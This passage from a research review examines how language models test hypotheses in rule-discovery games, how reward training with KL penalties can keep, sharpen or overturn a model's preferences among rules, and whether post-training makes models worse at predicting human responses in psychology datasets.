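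Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the better habit permanent. They recorded the tests a model chose when told to try opposites, then fine-tuned the same model to choose such tests without that instruction. Qwen3-32B's success rose from 41% to 64%, and its ratio from 0.14 to 0.33. Its success also rose from 57% to 77% in a different game, where it had to work out which objects switch on a machine. The 8-billion-parameter model's gains in success were smaller and could be due to chance. Post-training can therefore change how a model tests its guesses, at least when the training examples demonstrate the new habit. Rewarding a model only for finding the right rule may or may not have the same effect.

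### Hidden categories of words

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) criticizes the number study for not tracking whether each guess was too narrow or too broad. For example, in a game that starts from −1, −21, −81, suppose the hidden rule is "all end in 1" and the model guesses "descending". Then 9, 6, 3 is a positive test because it fits the guess, but it refutes the guess because it breaks the hidden rule. The ratio still counts it as a sign of confirmation bias.

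Their own game uses words and is designed to make the player's first guess too narrow. The player sees three examples from a narrow category, such as the vertebrates "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", but the hidden rule is a broader category, such as "animal". On each of up to 20 turns, the player either tests three new items, giving its current guess and a reason, or submits a final answer. A wrong answer doesn't end the game. Twelve models each played 100 games, and a separate copy of the same model gave the feedback.

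The best reasoning models, GPT-5.2-Chat and GPT-OSS-120B, solved 75% and 68% of the games. The best instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3.1, solved 41%. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow instructions but not to write out long reasoning first. Two other reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano (12%) and Qwen3.5-9B (21%), solved fewer games than any of the instruction-tuned models.

Between 66% and 82% of the instruction-tuned models' tests were positive, compared with 39% for GPT-5-Mini, 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and 24% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5.2-Chat therefore ran nearly three negative tests for each positive one, the opposite of what most of Wason's students did. GPT-OSS-20B's tests also refuted its current guess about 59% of the time, compared with 18% for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama relied instead on having its submitted answers rejected, and it submitted almost seven per game.

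Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that negative testing is the main reason models succeed. Across the twelve models, the share of positive tests has a strong negative correlation with the success rate (−0.78). The same pattern appears within models. In the games GPT-5.2-Chat solved, 20% of its tests were positive, compared with 50% in the games it failed. But some games are harder than others, and a model may fall back on positive tests in the harder ones because it can't come up with a good alternative. Most models solved at most 30% of the games whose hidden category was "artifact", and the models also made the most positive tests in those games.

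The game can't show whether these models choose their tests well in general. For almost every model, the current guess was too narrow on more than half of the turns, so a player that always made negative tests would seem to choose well. A fair check would include games in which the first guess is too broad, to see whether GPT-5.2-Chat switches to positive tests. It would also include people, who did not play this game.

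When the models failed, many had turned to rules about the words themselves, such as "all items start with the letter a". At least one such guess appeared in 92% of the games GPT-5.2-Chat failed and 98% of those GLM-5 failed, significantly more often than in the games they solved. Failed games last longer, which leaves more time for odd guesses. Still, spelling is an unlikely basis for grouping a bat with a skimmer, and it would be useful to know how often people guess such rules.

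### Why reasoning seems to have opposite effects

In the word game, the strongest reasoning models make far fewer positive tests than instruction-tuned models. In the number game, however, turning on thinking makes positive tests more common. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio of negative to positive tests fell from 0.50 (one negative test for every two positive ones) to 0.14 (one for every seven). The two smaller Qwen3 models changed in the same direction.

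The two studies made different comparisons. Jhaveri and colleagues switched thinking on and off in the same weights, so they measured the effect of writing out reasoning while playing. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared models that also differ in size, training data and developer. Even in the number game, the most successful model with thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest ratio of the six. The most successful models in both games therefore make relatively many negative tests, and the studies disagree only about what happens when a given model starts to reason.

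The measures differ too, and this may explain part of the drop. In the number game, a program checks whether a triple fits the stated guess. In the word game, the model that gives the feedback reads the player's reasons and decides whether the player expected the items to fit. Suppose a model guesses "all prime", means to test another set of primes, and carelessly proposes 2, 4, 35. That is a negative test by the number game's measure but a positive one by the word game's. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote about seven tokens per turn, too few to check its proposals. Thinking may lower the ratio by preventing such mistakes, without making the model more inclined to confirm its guess. Applying both measures to the same games would test this conjecture.

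Thinking also helped the Qwen3 models gain more from the rounds after their first guess. Those rounds added 13 to 26 percentage points to their success rate with thinking on, despite the lower ratio, compared with 5 to 10 with thinking off. A model can evidently gain more from how it uses the answers than it loses by asking less informative questions.

Neither study isolates the effect of reward training. Qwen3 has the same training whether thinking is on or off, and the reasoning and instruction-tuned models in the word game differ in much more than reward training. The closest comparison of training is between Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning that Llama model on reasoning written by its reward-trained model R1. Success rose from 21% to 35%, and the ratio fell from 0.37 to 0.32. But that fine-tuning was supervised, and the new model also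 generates reasoning before it answers. Isolating the effect would require testing the same base model before and after reward training, with the same amount of reasoning in each game.

### Do models act on the guesses they state?

In both games, a test is classified by comparing it with the guess the model has just stated, which makes sense only if the model is actually working from that guess. Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3-8B restate its guess ten times from the same point in a game, and the new versions agreed with the original 82% of the time. This shows that the stated guesses are fairly stable, but it doesn't show that they guide what the model does.

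Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared statements with actions in a text adventure called Hero's Journey. A guardian blocks a castle gate, and its class and role determine which weapon will defeat it. The player isn't told the rule, but reads accounts of earlier adventures, some of them irrelevant, and then has to go to the armory, buy a weapon, travel to the castle and fight. Buying the wrong weapon wastes the whole trip. In other tasks, the rule determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before or after buying the weapon. The accounts are fixed, so the player infers the rule from given examples, but then has to act on it.

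The action score is 1 if a player always succeeds at the first attempt, and 0 if the player fails or needs as many attempts as trying everything would. A separate score, also from 0 to 1, measures how well the player states the rule. Six models and seven people took part. The table shows four of the eight tasks, with the action score before the slash and the stated-rule score after it.

| Hidden rule | People | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
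|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the weapon's size, role sets its color | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.91 / 0.80 | 0.93 / 0.60 |
| Class sets the size, except that one role always needs the same weapon | 0.78 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.83 / 0.42 |
| Class decides whether role sets the size or the color | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.38 / 0.20 | 0.35 / 0.00 |
| Class sets the extra step, role sets when to do it | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.12 / 0.07 |

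A model's score for acting on a rule can be higher or lower than its score for stating it. On the task where one role overrides class, GPT-5.4-mini acted slightly better than people but stated the rule much worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for action on that task and zero for its statements. On the last task in the table, GPT-OSS-120B could partly state the rule but hardly ever acted on it efficiently. Across all the tasks, the two scores correlated at 0.54 for the models and 0.85 for people.

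A model can do well without learning the rule by copying a weapon from the accounts, which often works when they mention only a few. To check for this, Zheng and colleagues varied how many useful accounts GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B saw. On most tasks, the action score rose until the accounts were enough to determine the rule and then leveled off, as expected of a player that learns the rule. On the task where class decides what role controls, the score peaked early and then fell, closely following that of a player that picks at random from the weapons it has seen.

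The human figures are rough because they come from only seven people, two linguists and five paid online workers, who attempted one version of each task while the models played twenty. People also lost points by mistyping names and walking to the wrong place, so their action scores understate how well they used the rules they had found. If the gap between 0.54 and 0.85 holds with more people, people's stated guesses are a better guide to what they are testing than models' stated guesses are, and counts of positive and negative tests will be less reliable for models.

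## Why would reward training change which rule a model prefers?

None of the comparisons so far isolates reward training, so they can't show whether it makes models more or less humanlike. The mathematics of reward training gives some idea of what to expect. In an idealized version, training doesn't change a model's relative preference between two rules that earn the same reward. But the algorithms developers use can turn a slight preference into a strong one, and a small difference in reward can reverse the preference.

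### Reward training as Bayesian updating

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, writes the quantity to maximize as

J(q) = average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ old)

Here "old" is the starting model's probability distribution over outputs, and q is any distribution the model might have after training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from the starting model. It is the average of log(q(y)/old(y)) over outputs y drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A larger β increases the penalty for a given divergence.

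The distribution that maximizes J is

new(y) = old(y) × exp(reward(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solving this formula for the reward and substituting the result into J gives J(q) = β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ new). The first term is the same for every q, and the second is zero only when q equals "new".

The formula has the same form as the Bayesian calculation for the number game. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, with exp(reward/β) in place of the likelihood.

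Suppose a model answering a certain kind of problem follows rule A 30% of the time, rule B 20% and rule C 50%. A and B always give the right answer, which earns a reward of 1, and C always gives a wrong one, which earns 0. With β at 0.5, exp(1/0.5) is about 7.4, so the formula multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 7.4 and leaves C's unchanged. After rescaling to make the probabilities sum to 1, A has a probability of about 0.53, B 0.35 and C 0.12. A is still 1.5 times as probable as B, as it was before training.

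A smaller β removes more of C but doesn't change the ratio between A and B. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, which here means 60% A and 40% B.

Nothing in this calculation corresponds to the size principle. As with weak sampling, a narrow rule has no advantage over a broad one as long as both are right. Idealized reward training would therefore not teach a model to prefer narrow rules, nor would it remove that preference if the model already had it.

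Now suppose that B gets one training problem in ten wrong, so its average reward is 0.9, and that the model uses the same mix of rules on every problem. The odds of A against B are then 1.5 × exp(0.1/β). The table also shows the reverse case, in which A earns 0.9.

| β | Both earn 1 | A earns 1, B earns 0.9 | A earns 0.9, B earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 1 to 1.8 |
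| 0.02 | 1.5 to 1 | 223 to 1 | 1 to 99 |

The starting preference for A survives a small disadvantage in reward if the penalty is strong, but not if β is below about 0.25. If the model could instead choose a rule separately for each problem, it would only need to avoid B on the problems where B fails, and the ratio would stay at 1.5 on the others.

Developers often use penalty coefficients far below 0.5. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) compared 0.001 and 0.01, and *PrAg-PO* (2026), which proposes a training method for mathematical reasoning, treats 0.04 as strong. At 0.01, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-earning rule by about 22,000 at the optimum. Training usually stops well before the optimum, but a weak penalty still does little to protect an inherited preference for a rule that earns slightly less.

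### How the likelier rule pulls ahead

Training algorithms don't compute this optimum. Most of them follow a policy gradient, a series of small updates that each aim to raise the average reward a little. To see what this does to A and B, suppose the model has a score for each rule and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and rescales the results to add up to 1. Without a penalty, each update raises A's score in proportion to

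p(A) × (reward of A − average reward)

The factor p(A) comes from the softmax. Raising A's score by a small amount d adds p(A) × (1 − p(A)) × d to A's probability and subtracts p(A) × p(j) × d from the probability of every other rule j. Together, these changes alter the average reward by d times the expression above.

The average reward in the example starts at 0.5. A's score rises in proportion to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B's in proportion to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Both rules are always right, but A's score rises faster because the model already uses A more often. The next table shows these updates taken in very small steps, with no penalty and no sampling noise.

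| Answers still following C | Following A | Following B | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 to 1 |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 to 1 |

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the general equation behind this table in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* and argue that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable. They say the leading outcome's advantage grows exponentially, but that requires the gap between its reward and the average to stay roughly constant. Here the gap shrinks as C disappears, so A's lead grows more and more slowly. How much the preference sharpens depends partly on how long training continues after the model gets nearly everything right. A penalty pulls the odds back toward 1.5 to 1, but only weakly if β is small.

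Real algorithms also estimate each update from a handful of outputs. If B has fallen to 1% and the algorithm samples eight answers per problem, about 92% of these sets of eight contain no B, and rewarding A in such a set makes B even less likely. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trained a toy model in which several correct answers were equally likely at first. Chance differences in the samples were enough to make it collapse onto one of them. A general rule may be less likely to disappear than a single answer, because it can also appear in the samples for other problems. But if the preference between two rules depends on chance, repeated training runs from the same model should sometimes end with different preferences.

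A penalty can also fail because a network can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. One candidate model is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost exactly as the starting model did. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The published probabilities imply that the objective favors the second model once β falls below about 0.06. Lowering β was supposed to bring the model closer to the filtered starting model, but here it moves the model further away.

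In *PrAg-PO*, strengthening the penalty by raising its coefficient to 0.04 delayed collapse but led to much lower accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds the same trade-off in theory, where a penalty preserves variety but somewhat lowers training accuracy. In the experiments in *ARMOR* (2026), a stronger penalty sharply reduced the divergence it targeted, but the trained models still neglected some outputs that the starting model produced. Some developers drop the penalty entirely.

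Sinha and colleagues also tested language models on HypoSpace, whose tasks each have many hypotheses that fit the same observations. These tasks are closer to rule learning than those in most experiments on reward training. The researchers trained models with GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt. Although this training included a KL penalty, the models found only 16% of the causal diagrams that fit the data, 32% of the three-dimensional structures and 10% of the logical programs. When the researchers divided each reward by how common the outcome was in the sample, the figures rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. These results show that the choice of algorithm matters. However, the researchers don't report how many hypotheses the models found before training, so we can't tell how much ordinary reward training narrowed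 the models' choices.

In a simpler experiment, an agent could reach either of two equally rewarded goals on a grid, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. It reached both early in training but ended up going to the goal with 35 paths almost every time. Something similar could happen with rules. If a model can reach one rule by many lines of reasoning and another by only a few, the first has a higher starting probability, and reward training may amplify that advantage even if people find the two rules equally natural.

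### Features that are easy to extract

So far, A and B have been rules that the model already follows some of the time. Often a model follows neither rule before training, and the rule it learns depends on which one is easier to build from the features it already represents.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested this with GPT-2. They gave it the openings of film reviews and rewarded it for continuing some positively and others negatively. In one task, the continuation had to be positive if the prompt contained a rating above 6 out of 10. The word "review" appeared next to the rating in those prompts and no others, so the training data fit both the rule "be positive if the rating is high" and the rule "be positive if the word 'review' is there". They then tested the model on prompts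 that had only one of the two features.

They measured a feature's extractability by training a small classifier to detect it and calculating how much information the classifier needed, with less information meaning the feature was more extractable. When both rules fit every training prompt, the models did better on test prompts where the rules conflicted if the intended feature was more extractable relative to the other one. Since the reward didn't favor either rule, the models' preference for the more extractable feature is an inductive bias in the strict sense.

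Training data that contradicted the unintended rule could overcome the bias. In the task with the most extractable intended feature, the models needed no such data. In three others, whose intended features were progressively less extractable, about 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts had to contain the unintended feature without the intended one. In the hardest of these, which involved counting spaces, the model did badly on prompts with both features after this training. It may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt.

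Lovering and colleagues had found a similar pattern in supervised fine-tuning, so the bias isn't unique to reward training. The experiment also used a small, old model, tested one pair of features at a time, and included only runs in which training worked. It is useful here mainly because it shows why the formula for the optimum is incomplete. The formula includes each output's starting probability but not how easily a network can learn a rule.

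The measure of extractability doesn't involve people, either. It might be easy for a network to detect a particular word in a fixed position and hard for it to count spaces, while a person might never notice the word. Claude's rule about the second-smallest color number may be an example, since its input contained the numbers directly. But nobody has measured how extractable that feature was, so this is a guess.

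### One style of answer takes over

Zhao and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text, which let them trace each style of answer to its source. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked solutions. Two of these sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, used different styles of computer code, and the third used ordinary language. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school word problems, whatever the style.

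The models quickly settled on one style, usually the one that had been most accurate before reward training. A 150-million-parameter model that started with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style had switched almost entirely to TinyGSM by the end of its first pass through the problems. The policy-gradient expression allows for this because a style that receives less than the average reward becomes less likely, however common it is, and a rarer, more accurate style becomes more likely.

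But another model, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 text, settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style instead. It had started with a similar mix of styles, and its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate. Its overall accuracy fell as the OpenMathInstruct1 style took over. The simple calculation doesn't easily explain this, because if rewards were fixed, the more accurate style should eventually win. In a real network, though, the accuracy of each style changes during training, and an update that improves one style can damage another.

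The style a model settled on during reward training also depended on its size. After pretraining on all three sets, the 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM, while a billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language. Before reward training, the larger model had used ordinary language least often, and less accurately than TinyGSM. So neither a style's starting share nor its accuracy reliably predicts whether it will take over.

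These styles are different ways of writing a solution and can all express the same mathematical rule. The experiment is therefore evidence that reward training amplifies one pretrained behavior at the expense of others, but not that it changes which rule a model applies to new cases. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM is perhaps closer to the example of A and B. It began by mixing two kinds of quotation marks in its code and gradually settled on one, although the choice shouldn't affect whether an answer is correct.

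When Zhao and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01, the smaller model still preferred TinyGSM but kept giving some answers in ordinary language. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same as with the weaker penalty.

### Simplicity and primacy

*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that reward training without a penalty has a "simplicity bias". It models reasoning as a tree in which each step leads to several possible next steps. An "easy" line of reasoning uses only steps that the starting model is likely to take, and a "hard" one includes at least one unlikely step. As training continues, the probability of every hard line of reasoning falls toward zero, even if some problems can't be solved any other way.

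"Easy" here means familiar to the starting model, so a long and convoluted argument would count as easy if the model often produced it. This differs from the human preference for short rules. The proof also assumes that a line of reasoning works on more problems the more probable it was to begin with, so easy ones earn more reward on average. The bias therefore comes partly from unequal rewards and partly from the extra push that training gives likelier outputs.

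A simulation of a very small tree shows what the penalty does. The ratios in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Invalid | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22% | 8% | 70% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Plain policy gradient | 94% | 3% | 2% | 27.5 to 1 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 46% | 16% | 37% | 2.9 to 1 |
| Policy gradient, skipping easy cases | 50% | 17% | 33% | 2.8 to 1 |

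With the penalty, the ratio of easy to hard reasoning hardly changed, as the formula for the optimum predicts for equally rewarded outputs, but the penalty also left 37% of the outputs invalid. Training without the penalty also reduced valid reasoning on a second, untrained task from 21% to 2% of outputs. The simulated tree has only eight states, and Bu and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over directly to large models.

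In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study primacy bias, a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned early in training, in full-sized language models and a toy network. In the toy experiment, they pretrained an image classifier mostly on a few common digits and then rewarded it for correct labels. Reward training reduced the share of images it could label correctly at least once in several attempts. This share didn't fall for a network that started from random weights, which suggests that the earlier training caused the drop.

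They then reward-trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems of different difficulty. The table shows the share of problems in two separate tests that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% |

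Training on easy problems reduced the range of problems the model could solve, while training on hard ones roughly preserved it. With much longer training on hard problems, the model solved more of the problems it previously couldn't solve, but could no longer solve some easy ones.

These experiments measure which problems a model can solve rather than which rules it prefers, but they suggest that training may change a preference when problems are hard enough that the model's usual approach fails. Training can then reinforce a rare success with another approach. On easy problems, the usual approach already earns the reward, so training strengthens it. If humanlike and unhumanlike rules both solve the easy problems, a training set full of them should mostly reinforce whichever rule the model already preferred.

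### Why supervised fine-tuning can move a model further

Supervised fine-tuning has a different optimum. A model trained long enough to reproduce example answers will match the mix of rules in those answers, whatever it preferred before. If every example visibly follows rule B, the model should end up following B even if it initially did so only 1% of the time. The starting model matters more when the examples are ambiguous, as in Lovering and colleagues' experiments, because more than one rule fits them.

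*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reward training with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. At similar accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained models stayed closer to the starting model and kept more of their earlier abilities, even without a KL penalty. The similarity of internal representations to those of the starting model was 0.94 after reward training and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means identical.

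Further tests traced the difference to whether the training answers came from the model itself. In reward training, the model learns from its own current outputs, so it tends to adjust what it already does. The supervised examples for mathematics and science came from other models. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, had much the same effect as full reward training. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a toy network on answers chosen to be as close as possible to what it already produced, it forgot even less than with reward training. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the difference to training on the model's own outputs rather than to the KL penalty, and finds that supervised fine-tuning on the model's newly generated outputs also reduces forgetting.

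Nguyen and colleagues report a similar contrast among publicly released models. The reward-trained models had changed so little that a linear approximation around their starting weights predicted their outputs well, while the approximation failed for the supervised models. But this comparison isn't controlled. For instance, one of the supervised models had learned long written reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, and some of the reward-trained models started from that supervised model.

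Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that policy-gradient training ends at the correct distribution closest to the starting model. In the example, that would be 60% A and 40% B, but in the table A reaches 82% and B falls to 17%. The results differ because the proof requires the model to fit its own filtered answers almost perfectly at each step before it samples new ones, which preserves the ratio between A and B. Ordinary training takes a small step and then samples again, and a small step favors the more likely rule.

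Reward training can considerably strengthen a model's preference for one rule over another while keeping the model close to where it started. The ideal result, 60% A and 40% B, has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. The result with 82% A and 17% B has a divergence of only 0.76, even though the odds of A against B have more than tripled. Fine-tuning the model to follow only B would give a divergence of 1.61. A small divergence from the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the model has kept its preferences among rules.

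### When an inherited preference should survive

The theory and the experiments suggest three possible outcomes for a preference that a model has before reward training.

| Outcome | Conditions that make it more likely |
|---|---|
| Kept | The rules earn equal rewards, the penalty is strong enough to matter, and the model can represent the resulting mix |
| Sharpened | The rules earn equal rewards, the penalty is weak or absent, training is long, and each update uses few samples |
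| Overturned | The preferred rule earns less, another rule is easier to learn or to apply without mistakes, or chance favors a rule that started almost level |

A model can start with humanlike preferences and become less humanlike through sharpening alone. After seeing a single number, people spread their guesses over several rules. If a model starts with the same spread and reward training concentrates it on the leading rule, the model will still agree with people about which rule is best, but it will be much more certain. Detecting this change would require comparing probabilities, since the model's first choice stays the same. If the starting model's leading rule is one that people rarely consider, sharpening will make an existing difference larger.

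Whether reward training overturns a model's preference for a rule depends on details that developers rarely publish, such as how often each rule succeeds on the training problems. Rewarding correct answers favors the intended rule only if it gives different answers from its rivals on some of those problems. If it doesn't, the model can come to prefer a rule it applies more reliably, even one that people would find strange, because mistakes in applying the intended rule reduce the reward. The scoring method also matters. If the program that checks answers can read only one format, or if a scoring model has learned to give a certain style higher scores, rules that tend to produce that format or style gain an advantage unrelated to how well they explain the examples.

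## How far does post-training move models away from people?

In theory, reward training can keep, sharpen or overturn a model's preferences, so we need measurements to tell whether trained models end up less humanlike. The broadest measurement suggests that post-training as a whole makes models slightly worse at predicting what people do. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on hundreds of psychology experiments. These experiments range from gambling to word recognition, and few test how people choose between rules.

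### Predicting 26 million responses

The dataset, Psych-201, contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. Each transcript covers one person's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw, and each response. In one experiment, people judged whether compound words exist in English. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but also rejected "seaplane". A model that fits people well should assign some probability to mistakes like that.

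The researchers recorded the probability a model assigned to each human response, based on everything earlier in the transcript. The score is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so lower scores mean a better fit. If the model gave a 50% chance to the key the person pressed, the score is 0.69, and if it gave 10%, the score is 2.3. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% per response. Some experiments let people answer with any word they like, which makes high probabilities harder to reach.

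For each experiment, the team then calculated Cohen's d, the difference between two models' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A d of 0.14 means the post-trained model's average was 0.14 standard deviations worse. The first three rows below cover the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families.

| Post-trained models | Average d against the base model (positive means a worse fit to people) |
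|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.11 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 |
| Vision (extended to handle images) | 0.07 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

These effects are very small, since by a common convention even 0.2 counts as small, but they are consistent. The base model fit better in almost every direct comparison, whatever the family or size. Putting the transcripts in the chat format that instruction-tuned models expect made those models fit even worse, so the plain format doesn't seem to explain the base models' advantage.

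The difference between 0.11 and 0.14 doesn't measure the effect of reward training alone, because reasoning models have usually also had supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, and many instruction-tuned models have had some reward training. The method scores each response where it appears in the transcript, so the reasoning models didn't write out any reasoning first. The figure of 0.14 therefore describes a change in the weights and is weak evidence of how these models behave when they reason at length.

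### More than sharpening

A model could fit people's answers worse just by becoming too certain. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that predicts exactly those shares has an average score of 0.61. If training raises its probability for A to 95%, the score worsens to 0.93, even though A is still its most likely answer.

To check for this, Binz and colleagues counted how often the model's most likely answer matched the person's, using experiments with a fixed set of options. Post-trained models matched people less often than their base versions did. Sharpening alone would leave that count unchanged, so post-training must have changed which answer was most likely on some trials. The check doesn't show how much of the worse fit comes from these changes and how much from excess certainty.

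It also doesn't show that the model's own preferences changed. Each transcript includes the person's earlier responses, which a model can use to predict the next one. For example, someone who has wrongly rejected several real words will probably reject more. A post-trained model may be worse at detecting such habits, even if its own choices, made without a transcript, would be much like people's.

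### Newer models and different tasks

The gap seems to be growing across Qwen generations, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that newer post-training methods push models further from human behavior. But the newer base models also fit people better than the older ones, so the gap would have grown even if the post-trained models' fit had not changed.

Post-training reduced the fit in every domain, most of all in reasoning and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This explanation is consistent with the idea that reward training can overturn a preference when another one earns more reward.

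"Reasoning" is a broad category here, however. Its newly added experiments include logic problems, causal learning, spotting phishing emails, and finding a word that links three others, while category learning is listed separately. A large effect in "reasoning" is therefore only indirect evidence about which rule a model picks when several fit. Most of the reasoning tasks also have a right answer that people sometimes miss. In the number game, both "even numbers" and "powers of two" can be reasonable answers, so training for correctness need not favor either.

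### Where post-trained models predict people better

The disadvantage of post-trained models isn't universal. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games, one of them the Prisoner's Dilemma. For each pair, the researchers checked which model's probabilities correlated better with people's decisions. They excluded comparisons in which neither model predicted people moderately well, or in which one model often predicted something other than a valid move.

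The base model won 213 of the remaining 235 comparisons. It also won about five times as often as its partner when both models received the same text, whether plain or in chat format, so the format can't explain the result.

In games that people played only once, the pattern reversed, and post-trained models won about four times as often as base models at predicting people's choices. They won about twice as often at predicting choices between simple lotteries. Even in the repeated games, they did better in the first round, before the players had any history with each other. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pushes a model toward predicting what people ought to do. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. Human choices in these games also lean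 that way, so post-training improves predictions there, but it makes them worse once people start retaliating or returning favors.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training reduced the fit in every domain, including risky choices. The difference in measures may explain part of this. Suppose 60%, 50% and 40% of people choose the first option in three lotteries, and a model predicts 90%, 50% and 10%. Its predictions correlate perfectly with people's choices, but its average negative log-likelihood is 0.89, worse than the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. The Psych-201 score penalizes this kind of overconfidence, which doesn't lower a correlation. The lottery problems also came without any history, whereas the Psych-201 transcripts include the whole session.

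If the same pattern held in rule learning, post-training would make a model better at predicting people on tasks where most of them find the correct rule. It would make the model worse at predicting them on tasks where they make systematic mistakes, such as accepting any blue object when the rule is "the largest blue object". Nobody has tested this, and predicting people's choices is different from choosing as they do.

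### Training on human answers

Post-training can also move a model toward people. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama 3.1 70B model fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. On experiments unlike those it had trained on, Centaur's fit was better by d = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is about twice as large as the average loss from reasoning training.

Wu and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people less well than the ordinary chat version of the same Llama model. This result and Centaur's gain in Psych-201 can both be true. Wu and colleagues predicted average answers in a different format, while Centaur's gain was on transcripts laid out like its training data. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the layout, and some from having learned how variable people are. Neither would necessarily help Centaur predict an average answer in a new format.

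*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) found a similar contrast in written answers. It reports that training on people's preferences between answers doesn't by itself make a model's writing more humanlike, and can make it less so. Instruction-tuned models wrote longer and less varied answers than people. Fine-tuning on human answers brought length and variety closer to human levels in all four tests and made the answers harder to tell from human ones. Asking a model to write like an ordinary Reddit user had a smaller and less consistent effect. In Psych-201, too, telling a model the participant's age, education and other details hardly changed its predictions, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02.

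So the training objective matters. People may prefer an answer that few of them would have written, and a program that checks mathematics gives no credit for a typical human mistake. But Centaur and the model trained on human answers both learned by supervised fine-tuning. A fair comparison with reward training would reward a model for giving humanlike answers, and neither study shows what effect that would have.

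### How a kernel reveals a preference for smooth functions

Akata and colleagues' study of function learning measures an inductive bias before and after both kinds of training, so it bears more directly on rule learning than Psych-201 does. The study's main tool is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A Gaussian process has a kernel, which says how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, depending on the distance between the inputs. The two most different kernels in the study are, up to a constant,

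rough: exp(−distance/ℓ)

smooth: exp(−distance²/(2ℓ))

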